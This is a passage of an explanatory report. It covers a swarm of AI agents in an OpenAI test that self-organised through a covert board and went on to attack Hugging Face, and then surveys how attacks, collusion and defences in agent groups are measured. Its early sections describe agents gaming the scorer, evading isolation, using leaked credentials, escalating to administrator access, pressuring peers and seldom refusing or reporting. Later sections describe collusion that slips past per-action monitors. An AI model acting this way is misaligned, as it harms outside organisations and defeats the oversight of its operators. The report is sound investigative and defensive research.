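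The mistake was hard to correct because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it couldn't tell the others its score. Nearly all the agents also ran on the same model and relied on the same paper, so their agreement added little evidence.

### One coordinator among many

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings so that it could take over the research. The new agent noted in its reasoning that too many agents were duplicating each other's work. It began assigning them to separate projects, although nobody had made it an orchestrator.

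The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed parts on to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

Every agent could read the whole board, and agents other than the main coordinator sent about 90% of the assignments, so the group's topology was not a star. Removing the coordinator would have left most of the task-giving in place, although some projects depended on it. One such project began when an agent proposed leaving behind a small program that would send the board information about the scorer after the agent had submitted its answer. Several agents tried this on 9 July, but interest faded. The coordinator revived the project by appointing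 agents to run it and recruit volunteers, and two days later a volunteer's program sent back part of the command that started the scorer.

This project is also the clearest evidence that the group could do something a lone agent could not. A lone agent, however capable, cannot receive information after it submits because its run is over, so another agent has to receive it.

### Rules for shared resources

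Hundreds of agents working on the same files can easily undo each other's work. The agents began to mark files and projects with an owner, and to post HOLD, STOP or VETO to tell others to wait or give up a plan.

One team had agreed that only one agent would write to a shared file. The file disappeared and its owner stopped responding. Another member had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. Other agents followed the form of the rules but not their purpose. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and took the silence as consent. Another found that someone had changed its files despite a HOLD.

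Some practices spread by imitation. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox, a folder where others could leave messages for it, but no other agent used it. Five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time others adopted the practice.

The board had no way to check who had written a message. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began using digital signatures, and at least 19 of them sent 429 signed messages that day. However, at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

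A veto could also limit harm to outsiders. One agent had gained access to an email account and asked the board for consent to write to a researcher and request a private dataset. It dropped the plan when another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person. The agent that objected had also found the Hugging Face login details and the first way to read data from the company's servers.

### Agents that risked their own task

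Some experiments could crash the agent that ran them or destroy the program it was supposed to break into, and the agent would then almost certainly fail. The coordinator had some agents act as recruiters, finding others with little budget left and persuading them to volunteer for these experiments. The recruiters were working on the same problem as the agents they pressured, unlike the forum agents in AE Studio's test, who pressed outsiders to give up a secret.

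One agent that had volunteered for an experiment tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent replied that the volunteer should keep its promise, since it had already lost its chance of a valid score and the result would save hundreds of others. The volunteer appears to have gone ahead. In an earlier experiment, an agent tried to force a restart of its own system and promised to report back, but never did. Within about ten minutes, the other agents were warning each other not to repeat the test.

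These agents often wrote that they wanted to help their peers, but many thought they had little to lose because they had already seen the calculated flag and believed the scorer would find it in their transcripts and disqualify them. One agent had been the first to suggest sending back information about the scorer, but when its own turn came, it decided that the possible gain didn't justify the risk to its score. It deleted its program minutes before submitting.

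### From cheating to an attack

The attack grew out of this search for information about the scorer. On 9 July, the founder noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face with records of another model's attempts at a similar test, and asked whether any agent had login details. The next day, an agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and it posted them to the board.

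Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return private data. After another agent confirmed the method and shared it, hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on one of the servers, then coordinated the attack by assigning other agents to different parts of it. According to OpenAI, the agents took under 13 hours to go from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

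As the attack grew, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined it. That rate may not apply to all the agents in the test, because those that used the board had already chosen to cooperate outside the rules. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the low end of "tens of thousands", only 6% ever used the board.

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

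| Motive found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the transcripts mentioned an assignment, so most of these agents seem to have joined because the board made the attack look useful, not because another agent told them to.

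The attack slowed after about 01:30 on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. An outside process probably ended their runs, but the investigators don't know which one. The agents had also found little that helped them with the scorer. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### The agent that declined

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but continued, reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, because of the ethical risk, but kept using the stolen access.

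One agent inferred that another had uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face, perhaps to reach hidden records, and refused to take part. This is the only ethical refusal that Wijk and colleagues describe. If slightly more than 90% of the 533 agents joined, up to about 50 did not, but the others may have run out of budget or been busy with something else.

No agent is known to have warned a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no way to contact anyone. A few instead posted their concerns on the message board, where the other participants in the attack would read them.

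### Three accounts of the attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. Hugging Face had recognised that a swarm of AI agents was responsible but could not tell who had sent them. The agents came from an OpenAI test with its filters turned off, whereas Hugging Face suggested that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an open model without restrictions. Its records showed many coordinated actions but did not reveal that the agents had taken them without orders.

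| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Log of over 17,000 attacker actions | Records of its own systems, tests and training | 1.2 million board entries and about 1,300 transcripts |
| Source of the attack | Unknown model and operator | Agents in its own test | Agents in OpenAI's test |
| Main motive | Not stated | Finding solutions | Understanding the scorer |

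The two later reports disagree about the motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online, and describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal those solutions. Wijk and colleagues think that about 60% of the 100 agents in their analysis mainly wanted to know how the scorer worked, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other attempts.

The agents' situation favours the second view. They could already calculate the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so a stolen answer key would have added little. But the two motives overlap, because a record of a successful attempt might show both a solution and how the scorer had treated it. Also, a model sorted the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. The distinction matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would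 not have stopped agents that were looking for the scorer's code.

The reports also differ on how much of the break-in was joint work. In one passage, OpenAI attributes the main series of intrusions to a single instance of the research model, while Wijk and colleagues attribute the key steps to different agents. An outsider can't settle this from the published evidence.

### What the investigators could check

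OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their decisions about the text.

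On their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, which later turned out to contain only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. To test it, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. They estimate that the final set covers slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, and some transcripts have gaps. About 7% of the transcripts contain small passages that agents falsified while testing ways to deceive the scorer.

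Nobody could have read all this material in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. That model had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no case of it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of motive, sacrifice or skilful teamwork, which a model sympathetic to the agents could easily exaggerate.

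### Why the agents organised

Training probably explains why the agents treated strangers' messages as a chance to cooperate. OpenAI trains its leading models to divide work among themselves through an official messaging tool. It found that some had also learned during training to use improvised channels, which could raise their scores. In one of the research model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with agents that shouldn't have it, rose sharply.

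Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who has described this training in interviews, says that cooperation was "a very difficult thing to train". According to Understanding AI, he explained that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. If so, a capable model would not automatically have cooperated as the agents on the board did. But Brown was describing OpenAI's models in general, and neither he nor the published reports compare the research model with a version that lacked this training.

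The unsolvable tasks gave the agents a reason to look for help. The message boards in May began similarly, when agents needed files they couldn't reach. But unsolvable tasks don't explain why the agents worked together, since each could have kept trying to cheat alone.

The number of agents made a rare discovery more likely. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of inventing a way to contact the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% with 100 agents and 86% with 20,000. After that, the others only need to find the messages. But a group's speed doesn't grow in proportion to its size. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, the speed of work grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so 700 agents would work about 26 to 98 times as fast as one. His estimate may not apply to the research model, but the duplicated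 work on the board suggests a similar loss.

Weak isolation was the only condition essential to the swarm, because the agents needed some connection. OpenAI missed chances to break that connection. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using the store as a message board, and the responders advised that the test could continue. After the crash in July, OpenAI fixed the flaws that had given agents administrator access, but its incident responders did not recognise the importance of the messages. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it bases this on a review after the event, when it knew what to look for.

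The evidence does not show how much each condition contributed, because all four were present at once. OpenAI could find out by repeating the test in a sealed environment and changing one condition at a time, for example by removing the unsolvable tasks or using a model without cooperative training.

### How special the conditions were

OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. In a later test, it found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers use. A single agent founded the board, so even this large improvement may not be enough when many agents run at once. For example, if 5% of agents would have misbehaved, a 200-fold reduction would still leave five out of 20,000.

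An experiment from March 2026 suggests that at least some of this behaviour doesn't need such unusual conditions. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, by the security company Irregular, describes a simulated network for a fictional firm, MegaCorp, where agents did routine jobs such as researching documents, helping with writing and maintaining backups. Irregular wanted to know whether agents would decide on their own to carry out a cyberattack. According to TechRadar's *'No one asked them to'*, in several runs the agents looked for security flaws, gave themselves extra permissions, disabled protections and moved sensitive information out of the company's systems.

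The agents ran on publicly available models from Google, X, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the behaviour was not limited to OpenAI's research model. The Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'* reports that some also pressured other agents to get around safety checks. Dan Lahav, Irregular's co-founder, calls AI "a new form of insider risk".

Irregular built MegaCorp to reproduce behaviour it had already seen in real systems, including an agent that gained full control of a machine without asking. The experiment is good evidence that agents can turn an ordinary assignment into an attack, but "several runs" doesn't indicate how often they would do so in a real company. It is much weaker evidence that agents can organise themselves. MegaCorp's agents belonged to one simulated workplace, while OpenAI's had to discover that the others existed, and no published MegaCorp result resembles a board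 with hundreds of members and its own rules.

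## How the attack surface is measured

Most of the experiments described so far report how often an attack succeeded, but two rates are comparable only if they count the same event. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main purpose is to test the security of groups of agents. Thirteen calculate their own attack success rate, and they differ in what they count and in what has to happen for an attack to succeed.

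### Different events under one name

Suppose researchers send the false invoice to the five-agent office assistant 100 times. In 40 runs, exactly one agent does something harmful, such as copying the false account number into the notes. In another 20 runs, two agents do. The firm makes a false payment in 30 runs. The attack success rate is 60% if the researchers count runs with any harmful action and 30% if they count runs with a false payment. It is 16% if they count each agent in each run separately, because agents did something harmful in 80 of 500 cases.

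Published definitions of a successful attack differ just as much. In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) attacked a finance system made up of seven specialist agents. They count an attack as successful when the malicious agent has acted, the system has finished its task with a valid response, and no filter or defence has stopped the run. The final decision doesn't have to be wrong, and they score the damage separately. In *ORBIT*, an attack succeeds as soon as one agent carries out a harmful action. Zhang and colleagues required their worm to complete three steps to succeed, but allowed it up to three attempts.

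The choice of unit matters most when groups differ in size. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of doing something harmful, a lone agent fails in 5% of runs and a group of five fails in 23% under ORBIT's rule. The group is more dangerous to its owner because it has more members, not because they exchange messages.

A rate's meaning also depends on its denominator. *AgentLeak* (2026) reports on 4,979 recorded runs of groups of agents that handled private data. In 2,076 runs (41.7%), the final answer passed every privacy check, but the agents' messages or memory exposed sensitive information. The paper also describes this as 41.7% of all *violations*, but the figure is a share of all runs. If some runs leaked nothing, an audit of final answers would have missed more than 41.7% of the runs that did leak.

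In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They argue that many claims about which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, compare unlike quantities or use measurements that don't capture what they should. Yang and colleagues suggest giving measures more specific names, such as success per run, per message or per agent, and stating which event is counted.

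### Scoring each stage

Even a well-defined overall rate doesn't show where attacks stopped. Suppose the firm and its supplier each test their own group of agents and record the results at three stages. Each rate in the table is calculated only from the attacks that got through the previous stage.

| Group | Attack enters | An agent passes it on | An agent carries it out | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
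| The firm's | 80% | 50% | 60% | 24% |
| The supplier's | 30% | 100% | 80% | 24% |

An entry filter that admits only 30% of attacks would cut the firm's overall rate to 9%. It would not lower the supplier's rate, because the supplier's group already stops that many. The supplier needs a check on messages between agents, since its agents pass on everything they receive. If that check stopped half of the attacks, the supplier's overall rate would fall to 12%.

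These forecasts assume that a repair at one stage leaves the later rates unchanged. But an entry filter may catch mainly crude attacks, and the remaining ones may be harder for later agents to recognise. If the firm's later rates rose to 80% and 75% as a result, its overall rate would be 18% instead of the forecast 9%. The firm therefore has to repeat the whole test after the repair.

In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) applied this kind of scoring by adding a unique random marker to each injected instruction and recording whether an agent read the marker, stored it, passed it on and acted on it. Agents built on all five models read the marker every time, so the differences between models arose at later stages. The method works well as long as agents copy the marker. If an agent rewords the instruction and drops the marker, the record shows the attack ending there, even though the reworded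 instruction may persist.

A full record of what the agents do may not show which events depended on which. Twenty of the 44 works in Yang and colleagues' audit use full records of each run, but only one of them, Agent-BOM, explicitly maps these dependencies. A full record of the office assistant might show that the mail agent read an email, the notes changed, and the payment agent sent money, but not whether the payment agent took the account number from the notes or from the contract. A map of dependencies would add that link, and the researchers could test it by replaying the run with the note removed.

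### Testing for an interaction effect

Researchers need a separate comparison to measure the interaction effect.

Suppose researchers run the invoice attack on the office assistant 200 times, and the assistant makes the false payment in 90 runs (45%). They then give a single agent the same model, all five agents' tools and the same email, and it makes the false payment in 30 of 200 runs (15%). The measured gap is 30 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true gap is probably between about 21 and 39 points. With the same percentages but only 20 runs on each side, the range would be about 3 to 57 points.

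This baseline changes several things at once, because the lone agent also has different instructions and keeps the whole task in one context. A more precise test keeps all five agents and removes one link. If the researchers stop the payment agent from reading the shared notes, and false payments fall from 45% to 20%, then 25 percentage points of the failure rate depended on the notes. In the remaining 20%, the attack reached the payment agent another way, probably through the orchestrator.

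Removing a link can also stop the group from working. If the payment agent can't find any account number without the notes, false payments will fall only because all payments do. The researchers should therefore make the same change while the group handles genuine invoices, to see whether those payments fall too. It may be better to replace the notes with ones from a run without an attack, so that the agents can still work normally.

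An average difference of zero can be misleading too. The group might fail on 20 invoices that the lone agent handles correctly, while the lone agent fails on 20 that the group gets right. Running both on the same invoices and comparing the results for each one would reveal this.

Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways in which interaction can contribute to a failure. The rates in the table are invented.

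| Effect | Without the link | With the link | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 15% | 15% | An agent obeys the email whether or not it has colleagues |
| Amplified | 15% | 45% | Shared notes carry the false number to an agent that can pay |
| Composition-induced | 0% | 45% | Two harmless fragments become an instruction when the orchestrator joins them |
| Structurally multi-agent | No meaningful rate | 45% | Two agents agree to rig a vote |

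To study composition-induced effects, researchers can also test the parts separately. Yang and colleagues cite *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks*, which tested each fragment alone and then the fragments together.

Researchers need a different comparison for collusion, because removing the link would reduce its rate to zero in every group, however serious the problem was. They can instead make a private channel public, as in the variation on Colosseum's test, or change how many votes a decision requires.

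Few studies make the right comparison. Of the 21 works in the audit that examined inherited or amplified effects, only six included a single-agent baseline. The other 15 show that an attack works on a group, but not that the group made it worse. Another count covers 36 works, some of them also among the 21, that examined effects with no meaningful single-agent version. Only 12 of the 36 varied the relation between the agents that they were studying.

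### What the other measures miss

Researchers have proposed several measures besides attack success, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Infected share over time | How fast and how far an instruction spreads | What the infected agents are able to do |
| Reach by topology | Which layouts carry an attack or a secret furthest | Differences in the agents' roles and permissions |
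| Leakage between agents | Private data in messages and memory | Whether anyone misuses the data |
| Harm amplification | How much harm grows beyond the point of attack | The total amount of harm |
| Harm against useful work | What a defence costs in ordinary tasks | Attacks and tasks outside the test |
| Recovery | Whether the group becomes safe again | Attacks that nobody has detected |

Infected share and reach both leave out permissions, so one infected payment agent may matter more than four infected calendar agents.

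Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, measured reach and leakage together. They put private information in one agent's memory and had another agent try to extract it over ten rounds. Leakage was greater when the group had more links, when the two agents were closer together, and when the target was central. It rose mostly in the early rounds and then levelled off. Changing the model altered the amount of leakage but broadly preserved these patterns, so the ranking of layouts may be more reliable than any single leakage rate. Locations leaked more readily than identity credentials.

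*AgentLeak* measures leaks separately by where they occur. Messages between agents exposed private data at a rate of 68.8%, and shared memory at 46.7%. Neither rate measures the resulting harm, since an agent may receive a patient's address and never use it.

Rahman and colleagues tried to measure the spread of harm directly. They ran each request twice from the same starting data, once normally and once with an attack, and compared what each agent produced. Local harm is the change in the agents or channels that the attacker altered, and global harm is the change across all participating agents. Amplification is global harm divided by local harm.

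The amplification ratio can rank attacks differently from the damage they do. An attack whose damage grows from 0.02 to 0.10 has an amplification of 5, while one whose damage grows from 0.30 to 0.60 has an amplification of only 2 but ends up doing six times as much damage. In HARP's results, a single compromised specialist caused the strongest amplification, corrupted shared information had the highest success rate, and delayed or persistent attacks did the most damage. A developer who used only one of these measures would have missed the attacks that ranked worst on the other two.

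The score for changed output is also crude in places. For numbers, HARP divides the count of distinct numbers that appear in both runs by the count that appear in either, and subtracts the result from one. Suppose the normal run contains the amount 500, the account 17 and the risk score 2. If the attack changes the account to 71, two of the four distinct numbers appear in both runs and the score is 0.5. If it changes only the risk score to 3, the score is also 0.5, although the first change sends the money to the wrong account and the second may have no effect. HARP also compares names, text and verdicts, which should separate some of these cases.

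Yang and colleagues found that recovery has received the least attention of these measures, with more direct tests of prevention and containment. A proper test of recovery has to continue after the clean-up. For the office assistant, the researchers could clean the mail agent, process genuine invoices for a week, and check whether the false account number returned.

### What ORBIT varies and what it found

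To isolate one cause, a researcher needs to change one part of a test and keep the rest fixed. *ORBIT* extends Inspect, a testing program from the UK's AI Security Institute, to make this possible for groups. A researcher makes a choice in each of six layers:

- the agents, their links and what each can see of the others' work;
- the task, which may involve browsing, coding, using a desktop, customer service or sharing out resources;
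- the attack, which may be a harmful user request, a prompt injection, a compromised agent or collusion;
- the defence;
- the order in which the agents act;
- the scoring.

The researchers tested about 90 combinations. They compared four defences: security instructions, a monitor that judges each action separately, a guardian agent that also considers earlier actions, and a dual-model design in which one model reads untrusted material and gives the working agent only a summary.

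The clearest results come from a test in which several agents fixed different faults in the same software. In one version, a compromised agent secretly tried to insert a vulnerability. In the other, two agents colluded. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in 50 runs.

| Defence | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Security instructions | 64% | 40% |
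| Monitor | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian | 12% | 34% |
| Dual model | 48% | 24% |

The monitor stopped most attacks by a lone agent but gave no measurable protection against the pair. According to the researchers, this is because each colluding agent's actions look harmless separately. The guardian's record of earlier actions did not help either. However, a 30% rate in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 19% to 44%, so the test could have missed a modest benefit from any of the defences.

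The defences also had different drawbacks. With the dual-model design, the share of software faults that agents fixed fell by 9.2 percentage points, probably because the design's summaries left out useful details. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of ordinary tasks, but the agents tried again and completed about as much work as before. Making the monitor less strict removed the false alarms but raised the compromised agent's success rate from 12% to 30%.

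Security instructions reduced Qwen3-235B's success rate on harmful browser tasks from 36% to 7%, but had little measurable effect on the compromised agent. A developer who tested only harmful requests might have chosen the instructions and assumed they protected against both kinds of attack. Colluding agents also don't always gain an advantage. In a test where agents divided up software tickets, those that colluded did no better than the others, so there was no advantage for a defence to remove.

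ORBIT's attacks use fixed templates, which the researchers say probably makes the defences look better than they are. A real attacker can see that an attempt has failed and change it. If an attacker had ten independent attempts, each with a 12% chance of getting past the monitor, at least one would succeed about 72% of the time, which equals the success rate of a single attempt with no defence. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and a failed one might give the attacker away, but testing a single fixed attempt is still weak evidence of how well a defence would stop a persistent attacker.

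Scoring errors are a smaller problem. Another language model judged most of the results, and a human grader agreed with it on 91 of 100 sampled cases. Errors at that rate can't explain a drop from 72% to 12%, though they could account for some of the smaller gaps.

### Rankings that change with the test

A developer choosing a model for a group might look for the one with the lowest attack success rate. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) found that which model has the lowest rate can depend on where the attack enters. They gave lone agents a tool that an attacker controlled and hid an instruction either in the tool's output, which an agent reads after using the tool, or in the tool's description, which it reads beforehand. They kept the tasks, the wording of the attack and the test for success the same.

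The researchers tested 13 models on banking, travel, workplace chat and office tasks. Gemini 3 Flash followed the instruction 8.8% of the time when it was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 followed it 54.9% of the time in the output and 6.8% in the description. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (45%) ranked in the opposite order when the entry point changed. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so a model's rank on one entry point was almost useless for predicting its rank on the other.

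GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks through tool outputs, which would normally support a claim that it fails less than 1% of the time. But it failed 29.4% of the time when attacked through tool descriptions, and more testing of tool outputs would not have revealed this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) is about the difference between gaps in the evidence that more data can close and those it can't.

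Most models had no such large hidden weakness. Testing only tool outputs underestimated the higher of the two rates by 9.1 percentage points on average, but the median was 1.4, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the difference. A model's weaker entry point was also fairly stable. Results from three sets of tasks correctly predicted it on the fourth in 77% of cases, so earlier results could help a developer decide where to test first.

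The effect of defences also depended on where the attack entered. In banking tests with three models, repeating the user's request reduced the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks through tool descriptions rose slightly from 51.1%. A filter that withheld tool descriptions stopped both kinds of attack completely, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

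Sakib and colleagues tested only two entry points and one main type of injected text, and they didn't test groups of models. In a group, messages between agents and shared notes are also entry points, and a model that resists instructions in a tool's output might still follow them when they come from another agent. The study gives a good reason to test those entry points separately, but no estimate of how the results would differ.

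Different benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 benchmarks and ran 12 models on four of them. Agreement between the four rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Four unrelated rankings would average about 0.25. The benchmarks covered different risks, such as carrying out harmful requests and obeying injected instructions, so the low agreement doesn't mean they are faulty. But a model may be good at avoiding one risk and bad at avoiding another, so a developer can't treat a high score on one benchmark as a sign of general safety.

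Combining benchmarks would help, but they are rarely compatible. ASB, one of the earlier tools in *ORBIT*'s comparison, has 27 attacks and eight defences but tests only single agents. Another, MASpi, applies 23 attacks to groups built with seven frameworks, but all the attacks are prompt injections. Even benchmarks designed to be extended use different formats for tasks, attacks and scoring, so moving an attack between them requires extra software. That software also needs testing, because a small change in how it delivers the attack could change the result.

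### What a claim of defence must state

A claim that a defence "stops 90% of attacks" has the same problem as an undefined attack success rate. Yang and colleagues propose that every such claim cover five points. For example, a defence for the office assistant might compare each account number with the signed contract before the bank receives a payment order.

- **Path.** Which route to which harm does the defence block? This one blocks false payments that arise from a changed account number.
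- **Observation.** What can the defence see? It sees the payment order and the contract, but not the emails or the notes.
- **Intervention.** What can it change, and when? It can stop a payment before the money leaves.
- **Trust.** What has to remain sound? The contract must be genuine, and no agent under the attacker's control may be able to replace it.
- **Recovery.** What happens if the defence fails? The firm has to contact the bank, find every copy of the false number and confirm that later payments are correct.

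These answers make gaps in the defence easier to find. An attacker who can replace the contract gets past the check, and one who wants the firm to pay a genuine supplier twice never triggers it. The defence also leaves the false number in the notes, where another agent might copy it into a message to a customer.

ORBIT's monitor could observe only one action at a time. If claims about the monitor had included this limit, a developer would have known not to rely on it against collusion.

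A central monitor that receives every message may detect a pattern that no local check would find, but it also holds everyone's private information, and an attacker who controls it can hide any attack. Maris, a defence that checks messages and tool use against fixed rules, depends on all the relevant traffic passing through its checks. Its guarantee doesn't cover messages that two agents exchange through a shared file it doesn't check.

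The timing of a defence determines which repairs are still possible. SAIGuard predicts how a message would affect the group and can block it before delivery. A defence that acts only after delivery may also have to correct memories, withdraw permissions and check any agents that started in the meantime. Yang and colleagues therefore treat stopping the spread and repairing the damage as separate claims, each with its own evidence.

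### From five agents to thousands

Small tests can show that an attack is possible. They can also provide estimates for larger models. For example, Zhang and colleagues used their trials to project how a worm would spread among 40,000 agents. Small tests are much weaker evidence that a large group is safe.

Tests on small groups can miss failures that are rare for any one agent but likely to occur somewhere in a large group. Suppose researchers run a group of five agents 200 times and no agent misbehaves. If they treat these as 1,000 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. In a group of 5,000 agents, a rate of 0.3% would still mean 15 failures on average. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and even more if agents in the same run tend to fail together.

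Some failures cannot occur in a small group. If agents join an attack only after seeing ten others take part, a group of five will never show this behaviour, however often researchers repeat the test. In a group of thousands, a few early participants could lead many others to join. The rapid growth of the Hugging Face attack suggests that participation can encourage more participation, but it was a single event with no smaller group for comparison.

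Researchers could look for such a change by testing groups of, for example, 5, 20, 80 and 320 agents, giving each agent the same work and permissions. A steady failure rate per agent would lend some support to estimates for slightly larger groups. A sudden rise between 80 and 320 agents would mean that the results for 5 agents do not hold for 320, and that the results for 320 might not hold for 5,000.

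The published studies don't allow this comparison. Only 18 of the 44 audited works give the exact number of agents. Membership is fixed in 42 of the 44, and in the other two, agents can start a limited number of new agents under a single administrator. Yang and colleagues call for tests that have agents from different owners join and leave, and that check whether a removed agent loses its access.

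Cost is an obstacle to larger tests. In ORBIT, 50 runs of a coding task with four software faults cost about $41. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of faults, 50 runs with 1,000 faults would cost about $10,200, more than the roughly $8,000 the researchers spent on the entire project. The extra links in a mesh could make the actual cost even higher.
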